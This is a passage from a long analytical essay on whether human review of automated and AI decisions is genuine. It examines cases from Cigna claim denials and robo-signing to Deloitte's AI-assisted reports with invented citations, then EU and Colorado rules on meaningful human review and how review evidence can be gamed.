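Cigna disputes much of this account. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which both sides filed in a lawsuit over PxDx, Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It said its doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before they approved a denial, and that they could work efficiently because the policies already contained the medical reasoning. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

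Its argument has some merit when a clinic has merely entered the wrong code, because matching a code to a list takes little medical judgement. But a rule that requires a doctor presumably exists for patients whose cases don't fit the list, and a doctor can identify those patients only from their medical records.

The lawsuit, a proposed class action in California, has moved slowly. Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that Judge Dale Drozd dismissed the patients' claim for unpaid benefits in March 2025 but allowed them to amend it. They chose not to. He let some of them continue with claims for unfair competition and for breach of Cigna's duty to run the plans in its members' interests. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that he did so because Cigna's own requirements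 called for a human doctor to evaluate the need for care. The surviving claims therefore mainly concern how Cigna made its decisions rather than whether the plans covered the tests.

Three of the six original plaintiffs lost all their claims in that ruling, and a fourth left the case in August 2026 under an agreement recorded in the *Joint Stipulation* (2026). Later that month, the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) proposed a timetable under which both sides would argue until March 2027 over whether the remaining two plaintiffs can represent other patients. By then, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The defendants are Cigna companies, not the doctors who signed, and no court has yet decided whether the reviews were adequate.

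### Robo-signing

Many employees of American mortgage companies also signed documents without reading them, even though they, unlike the Cigna doctors, were signing under oath. When a borrower stopped paying, courts in many states required a sworn statement (an affidavit) from somebody with personal knowledge of the debt before the lender could take the house. In depositions in 2009 and 2010, a team leader at GMAC Mortgage testified that he signed about 10,000 affidavits and other foreclosure documents a month without checking the facts in them himself. That is about one a minute in a normal working month. The press called this "robo-signing", although no AI was involved.

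One of his affidavits reached Maine's highest court in *Federal National Mortgage Association v. Bradbury* (2011), which called it "a disturbing example of a reprehensible practice". At DocX, a company that prepared mortgage documents for lenders, staff even signed other people's names. Its founder, Lorraine Brown, admitted to a scheme that produced more than a million fraudulently signed and notarised documents, and received a five-year prison sentence in 2013.

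Companies bore most of the cost. In 2012, the five largest mortgage servicers, including GMAC's parent, agreed to a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 states. The settlement required people who signed affidavits to know the facts themselves or review reliable evidence of them, and it barred the companies from paying staff by volume in ways that encouraged haste. Every quarter, employees independent of those who prepared the affidavits had to check a sample of them.

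Most of the affidavits may have been right that the borrower was in default. In 2011, federal banking regulators examined about 2,800 foreclosure files at 14 servicers and found that the borrowers were seriously behind on their payments and that only a small number of the foreclosures should not have gone ahead. The signers had caught almost nothing because they had not looked, but a lender that counted only wrongful foreclosures might have concluded that its review was working.

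### Job centres in Poland and prisons in Catalonia

In 2014, Poland introduced software that sorted unemployed people into three categories, which determined the help they could get. A job centre clerk asked each person a set of questions and entered the answers, and the software calculated the category. Those it rated furthest from finding work could get very little help. Clerks could change the result, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reported in 2015 that they had done so in only 0.58% of cases. The foundation attributed this to a lack of time, fear of trouble with supervisors and a belief that the computer was objective.

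No clerk had to answer for a wrong category in Poland's profiling scheme. The country's human rights commissioner challenged the scheme, and in 2018 the Constitutional Tribunal ruled that parliament should have set out in a statute what data the software could use, instead of leaving this to a ministry. The ruling did not depend on whether the clerks' review was genuine. The government abandoned profiling in 2019.

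Prison staff in Catalonia overrule their software somewhat more often, but still rarely. Since 2009, they have used a tool called RisCanvi to estimate risks such as violent reoffending, self-harm and failure to return from leave. Staff enter information about the prisoner, up to 43 factors in the full version, and the tool rates the risk as low, medium or high. Staff can change the rating, and prison authorities and judges may consider it when deciding on leave or parole. In 2021, the newspaper *La Vanguardia* reported that staff disagreed with the tool in 3.2% of cases.

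In both systems, the person who reviewed the result had also supplied the information behind it. A Polish clerk who thought somebody deserved more help could have interpreted a vague answer generously before the software calculated anything. The statistics would count this as the clerk agreeing with the software, although the clerk had in effect overruled it in advance. A clerk who entered a wrong answer, meanwhile, would have had no reason to question the category it produced.

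### Why a low override rate proves so little

An override rate doesn't show what share of the software's mistakes reviewers caught, though critics often cite rates like 0.58% as proof of rubber-stamping. Suppose Polish clerks changed 58 categories out of every 10,000, each time correcting a mistake. They would have caught nearly all the mistakes if the software had made 60, but missed 1,942 if it had made 2,000.

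As before, *r* is the error rate and *d* the share of errors that reviewers catch. If they also overrule a share *f* of the correct outputs by mistake, the override rate is

*r* × *d* + (1 − *r*) × *f*.

An organisation that knows only the override rate cannot tell how often the system is wrong, how often reviewers catch its errors, or how often they overrule correct outputs. A high rate is therefore no more conclusive than a low one. Reviewers who overruled 10% of outputs at random would look vigilant, but if the system was wrong 1% of the time, 99 of every 100 changes would replace a correct output.

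The most direct way to tell whether a system is accurate or its reviewers are inattentive is to fully recheck a random sample of the outputs they approved. The second reviewer should not know what the first decided. If 300 randomly chosen approvals contain no error, the organisation can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all approvals are wrong. The quarterly checks in the mortgage settlement are based on the same idea. Planting errors, as in the experiments with translators, measures *d* directly but does not estimate how often the system itself is wrong.

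Appeals are weaker evidence because the people who appeal are not a random sample. Suppose an insurer rejects 1,000 claims, 50 patients appeal and 40 of them win. At least 4% of the denials were wrong. The true figure could be close to 4% if almost everyone with a good case appealed, or far higher if most people paid the bill instead. Former Cigna employees said the company knew that many patients would pay rather than appeal.

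Records of time and access can rule out a real review but cannot confirm one. If the average of 1.2 seconds is right, the doctors did not read the patients' files in ordinary PxDx cases, because no doctor can read a file that quickly. A record showing that a file was open for ten minutes would prove much less, because the doctor might have been doing something else.

None of this helps much when nobody can establish the right answer. The Polish categories had no correct value that an auditor could look up. RisCanvi's predictions can in principle turn out right or wrong, but a prisoner kept inside because of a high rating cannot show that they would not have reoffended if let out. In 2024, Eticas, a Barcelona firm that audits algorithms, had to study the tool from the outside, using interviews and public data. Even with a complete record of overrides, it could not have determined which of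 the prisoners denied leave could safely have had it.

### Reviewers who overruled the machine

The best field evidence that people can notice a machine's mistakes comes from a child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Since 2016, software there has given each report of possible abuse or neglect a risk score from 1 to 20. A call screener takes the report, searches the county's records and decides whether to investigate. According to a 2022 Associated Press investigation, social workers disagreed with the software about a third of the time.

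A technical fault let researchers test whether such disagreements were sensible. For a time, the software used wrong values for some of its inputs and showed screeners some wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova calculated the correct scores afterwards and found that screeners were less likely to follow the software when the score on the screen was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Inattentive screeners would have followed right and wrong scores equally often. However, the study judged scores only against the corrected ones, so it cannot show that the screeners' decisions were better for the children.

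Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) later found that if the county had followed the software alone, the gap between the shares of Black and white children it investigated would have been 20 percentage points. With the screeners' decisions, the gap was nine points. The smaller gap does not prove that each decision was right, but the screeners had a large effect, given that they could have just accepted the software's score.

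Radiologists in Hungarian breast screening overrode AI even more often. Ng and colleagues (2023) studied clinics where two radiologists first read every mammogram. If both decided against further tests but an AI system flagged the mammogram, another radiologist reviewed it. The AI flagged 7% to 11% of cases for this extra review. Radiologists then recalled only 0.16% to 0.30% of all women screened, so they rejected more than 95% of the AI's flags. The extra recalls found between 0.7 and 1.6 additional cancers per 1,000 women screened.

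The AI in the Hungarian system was worth using, even though its override rate alone made it look useless, because a missed cancer does far more harm than an extra review. The extra reviews made up 4% to 6% of the total reading workload. It also helped that the first two radiologists decided before the AI could influence them.

Translators routinely change machine output, but the experiment with planted errors showed that they can greatly improve a text and still miss critical errors. For example, a post-editor could rewrite half the sentences in a medicine leaflet and leave a wrong dose uncorrected.

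Full revision by a second person gives better protection if the reviser compares the translation with the original. In 2005, the Canadian researchers Brunette, Gagnon and Hine reported that revisers who did this produced clearly better texts than those who read only the translation, who sometimes introduced new errors. This was a controlled comparison, and agencies seldom publish what their revisers find in ordinary work, though they could easily count it. If revisers at a translation company corrected a number or a missing negation in one leaflet in 200, the company would know that they were checking and roughly how many such errors would remain without them.

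### Deloitte's reports for Australian governments

The consulting firm Deloitte seems to have had everything it needed to check its work properly. In December 2024, Australia's employment department hired it for about A$440,000 to review the system that automates penalties for people on welfare. The report, dated 4 July 2025, cited nonexistent academic works and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Anyone could have looked up the books and articles, and the team members were specialists who had set their own working methods.

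In a letter to the finance department that September, Deloitte (2025) explained that its staff had used generative AI near the end of the project to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format citations. All of them had received training on the importance of checking output against the sources. They had reviewed the AI's work but corrected only some of the errors. Six weeks later, the firm's chief executive apologised to the employment department. In that letter, Deloitte (2025) took responsibility for the fact that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed".

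Both letters could be true if somebody read the citations without looking them up. But the letters suggest different remedies. The firm would need a better check if trained people had carried out the required one and missed the errors, but would need to enforce the existing check if they had skipped it. Neither letter records who checked the footnotes or how, and without that record the department could not tell whether the check had been inadequate or skipped.

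A researcher outside the firm found the problem (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*). On the day the story broke, Deloitte assured the department that the errors were confined to the footnotes and reference list (HRD, *Deloitte's AI mess just got worse*). The discovery of the invented quotation later undermined that assurance. The department published a corrected report in October 2025. In February 2026 it had to correct and replace that version too (Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, 2025, *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review*), even though the scandal had shown what kind of error to look for.

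Deloitte repaid a little over A$97,000, about 22% of the contract's original value, according to CFO Dive. A partner left the firm after the affair, according to The Australian Financial Review's *Deloitte Partner Exits Following AI-Generated Error-Riddled Welfare System Report* (2025). The government began reviewing Deloitte's place on its list of approved suppliers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025).

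New contract templates from the Department of Finance also let an agency forbid AI or allow it on conditions. A supplier allowed to use AI may use only tools the agency has approved, and must check the quality of their output and keep detailed records of how it used them. The government also planned a clause keeping contractors fully responsible for their services whether or not they use generative AI, according to the Oberon Review. The record-keeping seems the most useful of these changes, because Deloitte was already responsible for its report under the old contract.

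These templates do not bind state governments, and a similar problem has since appeared in Western Australia. The state paid Deloitte A$166,000 for a study of a plan to merge three universities. *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report* (Stanciuc, 2026) says that critics found references to nonexistent sources, and journalists then found wrong totals in an appendix. The appendix gave the sum of two costs as A$399 million instead of A$659 million. Deloitte had disclosed in the report that it used AI for research, summaries and proofreading. The government said it had been told that the errors did not affect the findings, but it asked for a quick refund.

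It is unclear whether AI caused the wrong totals, since people also make arithmetic mistakes. The case still suggests that a refund and bad publicity did not lead Deloitte to check every reference. The A$97,000 refund was small for a firm of its size, though the damage to its reputation probably cost it more.

### A certificate without a reviewer

In *Arbuckle v. Tanner*, a father filed trial transcripts that he had made with AI tools, and they carried the certification of a real transcriber who had not seen them. He was representing himself in an appeal against a Canadian court order on parenting time and child support. The rules of the Nova Scotia Court of Appeal required a transcript from a certified court reporter. The transcriber told the other side's lawyer that she had neither prepared nor certified the transcripts.

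The litigant said the AI had copied the certification from a genuine transcript on his computer without his knowledge. That may be true, but he had also told the court that he had ordered the transcript from a transcription company. Mach (2026) reports in *Nova Scotia court tosses out self-represented litigant’s appeal after he blames AI* that Justice Robin Gogan dismissed the appeal in August 2026 and wrote that the case was "not about a rogue AI tool". In a passage quoted by LIANS, which advises Nova Scotia's lawyers, she found that he knew he had broken the rules and carried on. She called it "non-compliance well disguised as compliance".

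The opposing lawyer, Lynn Connors, discovered the deception by ordering her own transcript and comparing the two, which differed in 39 places. She then contacted the transcriber. Karl Hopkins, who works in the British public sector, points out in *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back* that nobody found the problem by looking harder at the same document. A court clerk who read the false transcript carefully would have seen a plausible text with a proper certificate.

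A genuine certificate can also mislead readers about how carefully a transcript was checked. In July 2026, an Indiana judge found errors that looked like the work of AI transcription software in an official transcript, and reminded the court reporter that proofreading was part of the job, according to 404 Media's *A Court Reporter Submitted AI-Generated Errors in Official Court Transcript, Judge Says*. The right person had produced the transcript, but apparently hadn't checked it carefully against the recording.

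Even when a reviewer catches an error, the uncorrected version can still be used. Hopkins describes a Florida lawyer who said he had found and removed invented authorities from an AI-generated draft, but the uncorrected version went to the court. In the leaflet case, the freelancer could correct the dose and the hospital could still print the earlier file. The patient would then read 25 ml, even though the freelancer had checked the leaflet competently and signed off honestly.

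### Time, information, authority and exposure

These reviewers differed in how long they had, what they could see, how freely they could disagree and what they stood to lose.

| Reviewer | Time | Information apart from the output | Authority to disagree | Personal exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cigna doctors | About 1.2 seconds, which Cigna disputes | Codes and policies; patient files reportedly unopened | Could decline to sign | Medical licence |
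| GMAC affidavit signer | About a minute | Loan records, not checked | Could decline to sign | Prosecution for a false oath |
| Polish clerks | Too little, according to Panoptykon | Their own interview | Could change the category, but feared supervisors | Trouble at work for disagreeing |
| Deloitte's team | Unknown | All published sources | Full | Job and reputation |
| Allegheny screeners | A full assessment of each call | The call and county records | Sometimes needed a supervisor's approval | Blame if a child came to harm |
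| Hungarian radiologists | A further reading of the images | The images themselves | Full | Medical licence |
| Opposing lawyer in *Arbuckle* | Enough to order a second transcript | An independent transcript | Could ask the court to dismiss the appeal | Her client's case |

Personal risk is the poorest guide to whether reviewers checked the work. The GMAC signer risked prosecution every time he signed, and the Cigna doctors could lose their medical licences, just as the Hungarian radiologists could. The Polish clerks' risk encouraged them to agree with the computer, because only disagreeing could get them into trouble. The Allegheny screeners had reason to fear both missing a child in danger and sending investigators to a family for no reason.

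Formal authority does not distinguish the cases well either, because almost every reviewer could refuse to sign off. The effort it took to refuse seems to matter more. A Cigna doctor who wanted to approve a claim would have had to interrupt a batch of 50, while the Hungarian radiologists could dismiss a warning as easily as accept it. But the Allegheny screeners sometimes needed permission to disagree and still disagreed, so extra effort does not always deter reviewers.

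Even conscientious reviewers could not have compared the output with the underlying records in the second or minute they had for each item. More time alone would not have been enough, though. Deloitte's team could have looked up four suspicious books and articles in a few minutes, and Deloitte has not blamed a shortage of time.

Whether reviewers had and used independent evidence comes closest to explaining the difference. The screeners had to take the call, the radiologists had to look at the images, and Connors had ordered her own transcript, so each would have formed a view from that evidence even if the machine's output had been perfect. The Cigna doctors, the GMAC signer and apparently Deloitte's staff started from a finished product and could complete their task by agreeing with it. The Polish clerks fit less neatly, because they had interviewed the person themselves and still almost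 never changed the category.

Seven cases cannot establish a cause, especially since several are known only because something went wrong. Reviewers who catch errors rarely attract journalists or lawsuits. The successful reviewers also had fewer items to review, so it is hard to tell how much the independent evidence helped and how much having time to examine it did. Workload and incentives may matter just as much. Cigna, for example, counted how many cases its doctors cleared, so a doctor who opened every file would have ranked last.

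## How the law can tell a real review from a signature

Some laws exempt a company from certain duties if a person, not software, makes the final decision. Others let a company act on an AI system's output only after a person has reviewed it. Both kinds of law give the company a reason to get someone's signature. A court or regulator has to work out whether the person who signed could have changed the result and seriously considered doing so.

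### Article 22 of the GDPR and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly serious way. The automatic refusal of a loan is the usual example. Explicit consent is one exception, but a person who consented can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

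A bank could try to escape Article 22 by having an employee click "approve" on every refusal. Under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities revised in 2018, a decision still counts as solely automated if an employee routinely applies the software's result without any real influence on it. To make the review more than a "token gesture", the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

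The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reasoned similarly in 2023, in a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated over suspected fraud. Uber said its employees had reviewed the decisions. The court found that Uber had not shown that their involvement was much more than symbolic.

In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union extended Article 22 to a company that did not make the final decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. After a bank refused someone a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA to explain the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms, withheld the details and argued that the decision was the bank's. The Court ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on that score. According to the German court that had referred the case, a low score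 led to a refusal almost every time. The Court also worried that applicants would otherwise have nobody to ask, because the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The SCHUFA test depends on what determined the outcome, so the presence of a loan officer does not by itself decide whether Article 22 applies. But the Court did not say how strong the score's influence must be, and a bank that follows a score in 95% of cases may simply agree with it. The patient in the leaflet case could not use Article 22, because a translation is not a decision about the patient. A rejected job applicant might be able to use it, and could claim compensation under the GDPR.

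### What an overseer must be able to do under the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act starts with the design of the system. Developers must build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
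- intervene in the system's operation or stop it.

When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two competent people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. These requirements do not apply before December 2027.

The AI Act is unusual in naming a psychological bias, and Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier doubt that regulators can enforce the provision. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), they point out that the Act requires developers to make awareness of the bias possible, which is not the same as reducing it. They also object that focusing on developers neglects other causes of the bias, such as the setting in which people use the system. They suggest that technical standards should refer to current research on how people work with AI.

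A developer could arguably comply by showing a warning on the screen. A regulator can check that the warning exists, but not whether a tired reviewer took notice of it. One wrong approval doesn't prove automation bias either, because the reviewer may have weighed the evidence and made an ordinary mistake. The bias is easier to measure in a group, as the brain-scan experiment did by comparing readers' ratings with and without AI. A regulator could require a similar comparison before a system goes on sale, which would test the effect of the design rather than the reviewer's state of mind.

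### Colorado's definition of meaningful review

Under Colorado's SB 26-189, human review before a decision can take a system outside the Act, which covers only software that "materially influences" the result. After an unfavourable decision, the person affected can request "meaningful human review", to the extent that this is commercially reasonable. The leaflet falls outside the Act, which excludes tools used solely to translate or summarise information for human review of administrative work.

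The Colorado General Assembly's definition of meaningful review requires a trained reviewer with authority to change the decision. The reviewer must consider the available primary evidence, have enough information to understand the main factors behind the output and the output's limitations, and not "default to the system output".

The state's attorney general is now writing rules to explain these terms. Draft Rule 8.7, on meaningful review, first appeared in August as Rule 7.7 of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026). Under the August version, the reviewer should, where feasible, not be the person who made the original decision or someone who works under them. Managers must not steer the reviewer or retaliate against them, and automated decision software may not assist with the review. The company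 must answer within 45 days and give reasons specific to the evidence. It must also keep a record of the reviewer's identity and training, the times of the review, the evidence available and a written justification.

One example in the August draft concerns a tenant whose landlord refuses to renew the lease because software predicts missed rent. The software counts violations of the rental agreement but has no record that the landlord investigated some of them and cleared the tenant. Running it again would give the same result, so the reviewer has to consider the tenant's evidence. Because the tenant could lose their home, the draft presumes that a review is commercially reasonable unless the landlord proves otherwise.

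In another example, a shop's software refuses a customer a credit card. The reviewer confirms that the software worked properly and that the customer's credit score was below the threshold, and may stop without examining the underlying evidence. This is hard to reconcile with the statute, under which a reviewer considers primary evidence. The draft also treats a full reversal as a sign of meaningful review. A company could exploit this by reversing a few decisions that cost it little, then citing them when somebody challenges a costlier one.

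### When an accurate reviewer agrees with the machine

The more disputed rule concerns review before a decision. In August, the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) set out two possible standards for "materially influence". Under both, a score, recommendation or similar output is presumed to have influenced a decision if it was about the person concerned, the decision-maker reviewed it before or while deciding, and it matches the outcome. A bank employee who sees the recommendation "decline", reads the file and declines the loan would trigger the presumption.

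Under the first standard, the bank could rebut it by showing, for example, that the employee had recorded an independent judgement before seeing the recommendation. Under the second, relevant evidence would be that the employee independently reviewed substantial other information, which supported the outcome, and had the authority and knowledge to decide. The second standard became Rule 6.1 in an interim draft of 6 October, according to *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, a submission for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (Crenshaw, 2026).

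The second standard is easier to meet and provides weaker evidence of independence. The radiologists in the mammogram experiment had the images, the training and the authority to disagree, and many still followed wrong suggestions. A hospital could probably have rebutted the presumption by showing that they had all three. A judgement recorded before the suggestion appeared would have been much better evidence of independence.

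The Chamber supports the second standard but wants to remove the condition about matching outcomes. Crenshaw argues that this condition confuses correlation with causation. He says the presumption applies even to a trained reviewer who reaches the same conclusion as the software on independent grounds, so the rule "penalizes accuracy rather than measuring it". He adds that companies will have less reason to pay for human review if the review does not protect them.

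A calculation supports part of this objection. If a reviewer and the software are each right in 95% of yes-or-no decisions, and their mistakes are independent, they agree in 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5% of cases. A reviewer who copies the software always agrees. One match is therefore almost no evidence that the software influenced the reviewer. A long run of matches is stronger evidence, because an independent reviewer would agree 50 times in a row less than 1% of the time. But if both were right in 99.9% of cases, they would agree 50 times in a row about 90% of the time, so even a long run is little evidence of influence on people who review a very accurate system.

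The objection is weaker against a presumption that the company can rebut, because the bank can keep a record of what its employee read, while the applicant cannot know it. The presumption also mainly triggers duties to inform people and offer them a review. It does not make anyone pay damages, although the same definition helps determine which discrimination claims fall under the Act's rule on dividing fault. A conscientious reviewer would have to spend a little time recording their reasons, which is a modest burden if the decision is about somebody's home or job.

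Consumer groups think the rules are too lenient. In July, the privacy organisation EPIC (2026) and two other groups urged the department to close loopholes in the statute. After the October hearing, EPIC called the proposed rules a positive step, but its lawyer Kara Williams warned that many of them would let deployers "continue to avoid responsibility". Under the second standard, for example, a company that rebuts the presumption may owe the applicant no explanation and no second review, so the applicant might never learn that software had recommended a rejection.

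California has a similar exemption. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that the state's rules cover only software that makes a significant decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. Meeting this test exempts an employer from the rules on automated decisions altogether, so employers have a strong incentive to make a review look better than it is.

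Colorado's rules were still proposals at the public hearing on 26 October, when business groups asked for changes and more time to comply, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. The securities industry group SIFMA (2026) wants no enforcement before 2028. It also objects to a provision that would suspend an unfavourable decision, where possible, while someone reviews it. The attorney general must adopt final rules by 1 January 2027, the day the Act takes effect. His office has said it will focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw points out that this statement does not bind the office.

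### Three hundred items in eight hours

Whatever the legal definition of review, a court can often start by calculating how much time the reviewer had for each item. A reviewer who approves 300 items in an eight-hour day has an average of 96 seconds for each, or 84 with an hour of breaks.

Whether 96 seconds is enough depends on the task. At the speed the translation company Semantix expects of its revisers, a 400-word leaflet takes 12 to 16 minutes, so one person could fully revise 30 to 40 in eight hours. If the hospital's records show 300 in that time, at least 260 did not get a full revision at that speed, and proving this requires no evidence of what the freelancer was thinking. But 96 seconds is ample time to find and compare the doses in the two texts.

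An average review time can also hide sensible priorities. A reviewer could spend 20 seconds on each of 250 simple items and almost eight minutes on each of the other 50, and the average would still be 96 seconds. A court should therefore ask for the time spent on each item, especially the one that caused the harm, because a high average would not excuse approving that item in three seconds.

### How companies and reviewers can game the evidence

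Besides review times, a court could ask which documents the reviewer opened, what reasons they recorded, whether they could reject an output and how many planted errors they caught. Companies and reviewers can manipulate all of this evidence once they know that liability depends on it.

| Evidence | What it can establish | How to game it |
|---|---|---|
| Time per item | That a review was too short to be real | Leave the item open, or add a timer that delays the approval button |
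| Log of sources opened | That the reviewer never looked at the original | Open every file without reading it |
| Written reasons | What the reviewer says they considered | Reuse a standard text or have an AI write one |
| Power to reject | That disagreement was possible | Grant the power on paper and penalise those who use it |
| Number of changes | That the reviewer sometimes disagreed | Make harmless changes to meet a quota |
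| Planted errors | What share of such errors reviewers catch | Plant obvious errors, or warn reviewers about the test |
| Second check of approved items | How many errors remain | Choose easy items, or show the second reviewer the first decision |

Written reasons deserve particular suspicion because any language model can now produce a specific, plausible justification from the file in seconds. A reason recorded before the reviewer sees the AI's output is more useful, because the reviewer cannot adapt the reason to match it. Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student, asked Colorado to require records made at the time showing what a human decision-maker actually considered (see *Making review rights usable* in Contestability). The August draft required a record of the evidence "available to the reviewer", so a company could comply even if the reviewer ignored all of that evidence.

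A test with planted errors is harder to fake if an outsider chooses the errors and mixes them into ordinary work, because the reviewer then has to find them. Small tests give imprecise results, though. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20 planted errors, the observed rate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 36% to 81%. With 120 out of 200, the range narrows to about 53% to 67%. A hospital can reach 200 planted errors by combining the results of all its reviewers, but a single freelancer rarely could.

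A court that set the pass mark at 95% of planted errors would fail nearly everyone, since unaided professional translators missed more than half in the experiment described earlier. It would be fairer to compare a hospital's reviewers with similar professionals who had enough time and access to the original. Even a good result proves only that the process generally works. To find out whether the freelancer checked the leaflet with the wrong dose, the court would still need the log for that leaflet.

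All these measures require a separate item that somebody can approve or reject, but AI agents often produce a stream of small actions. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, give the example of an agent that handles dozens of emails an hour for the head of a research group. If she had to approve every reply, she would lose most of the time the agent was meant to save. They propose that she set rules and limits in advance, specify when the agent must stop and ask her, and later inspect its logs and improve the rules. A court could then examine her instructions and what she did after each inspection. In their view, she must answer for the results even if she is not at fault, because she had the chance to take precautions. This is a claim about moral responsibility, and a legal duty to pay damages would need a separate argument.

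### Making liability depend on the conditions of review

If a deployer's choices can make a real review impossible, the reviewer's liability could depend on those choices. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, bases a proposal of this kind on the Learned Hand formula, an American test named after a judge. Under it, a party is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden *B* is smaller than the probability of harm *P* multiplied by the loss *L*:

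*B* < *P* × *L*.

Htin argues that the law should treat a deployer as negligent if it adds a human reviewer without designing the work around what people can do. Courts would distinguish real oversight from "warm body" roles, in which the person has no influence. For example, a judge might have to record reasons before seeing a defendant's risk score, and lending software might have to show when its output is uncertain. Deployers would also have to train reviewers on how the system fails. Htin cites the 2021 crash of Sriwijaya Air Flight 182, whose pilots did not monitor the engine instruments for several minutes after the automatic throttle malfunctioned.

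The formula also helps the reviewer. Fully revising 300 leaflets of 400 words would take at least 60 hours, so the freelancer could not have done it in one day, however careful they were. But they should be excused only for errors that the conditions explain, and the conditions would more easily explain missing a mistranslated clinical term than missing a wrong dose. If the hospital had told them to correct the style first, they would have a better excuse for missing the dose too.

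Htin proposes that the law presume a developer was negligent when its AI system causes harm that nobody can explain. The developer could rebut this presumption by proving that it had followed a recognised process for managing risks, such as the framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Relying on such proof is risky for the same reason that relying on sign-offs is, because a developer could document every step and still sell a system whose errors reviewers cannot find. Results from tests with real reviewers would be better evidence.

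Someone must also prove what the conditions were. The patient is least able to, having seen only the finished leaflet. The freelancer knows the day was rushed but may have no record of how many seconds each leaflet got or how often other reviewers missed the same kind of error. The hospital set the deadline and can log the work, so it is best placed to provide the proof. Colorado's August draft already partly follows this logic by requiring a company that refuses a review to prove, with specific evidence, that the review would not be commercially reasonable.

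The most workable rule would therefore make the hospital prove its case if it wanted to pass the loss to the freelancer. It would have to show that it gave the freelancer enough time, the original text and real power to reject the translation, and that reviewers in those conditions usually catch errors of this kind. Otherwise, the hospital would bear the loss. The patient could collect from the hospital without proving any of this, and the hospital would have a reason to keep honest records before anything went wrong.

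Freelancers who control their own workload should be an exception. If six hospitals each send a freelancer 50 leaflets and the freelancer promises to return all 300 the same day, each hospital's order may look reasonable. Only the freelancer knows the total, so the freelancer should have to explain it.

Hospitals might respond by asking freelancers to declare, with every batch, that they had enough time. A freelancer who needs the next order will sign either way, so a court should give the declaration no more weight than any other sign-off. A small deployer, such as a clinic that translates five leaflets a month, will never plant enough errors to calculate a meaningful detection rate. It could still show that the reviewer had both texts and half an hour for each leaflet, and that the clinic printed the corrected version.
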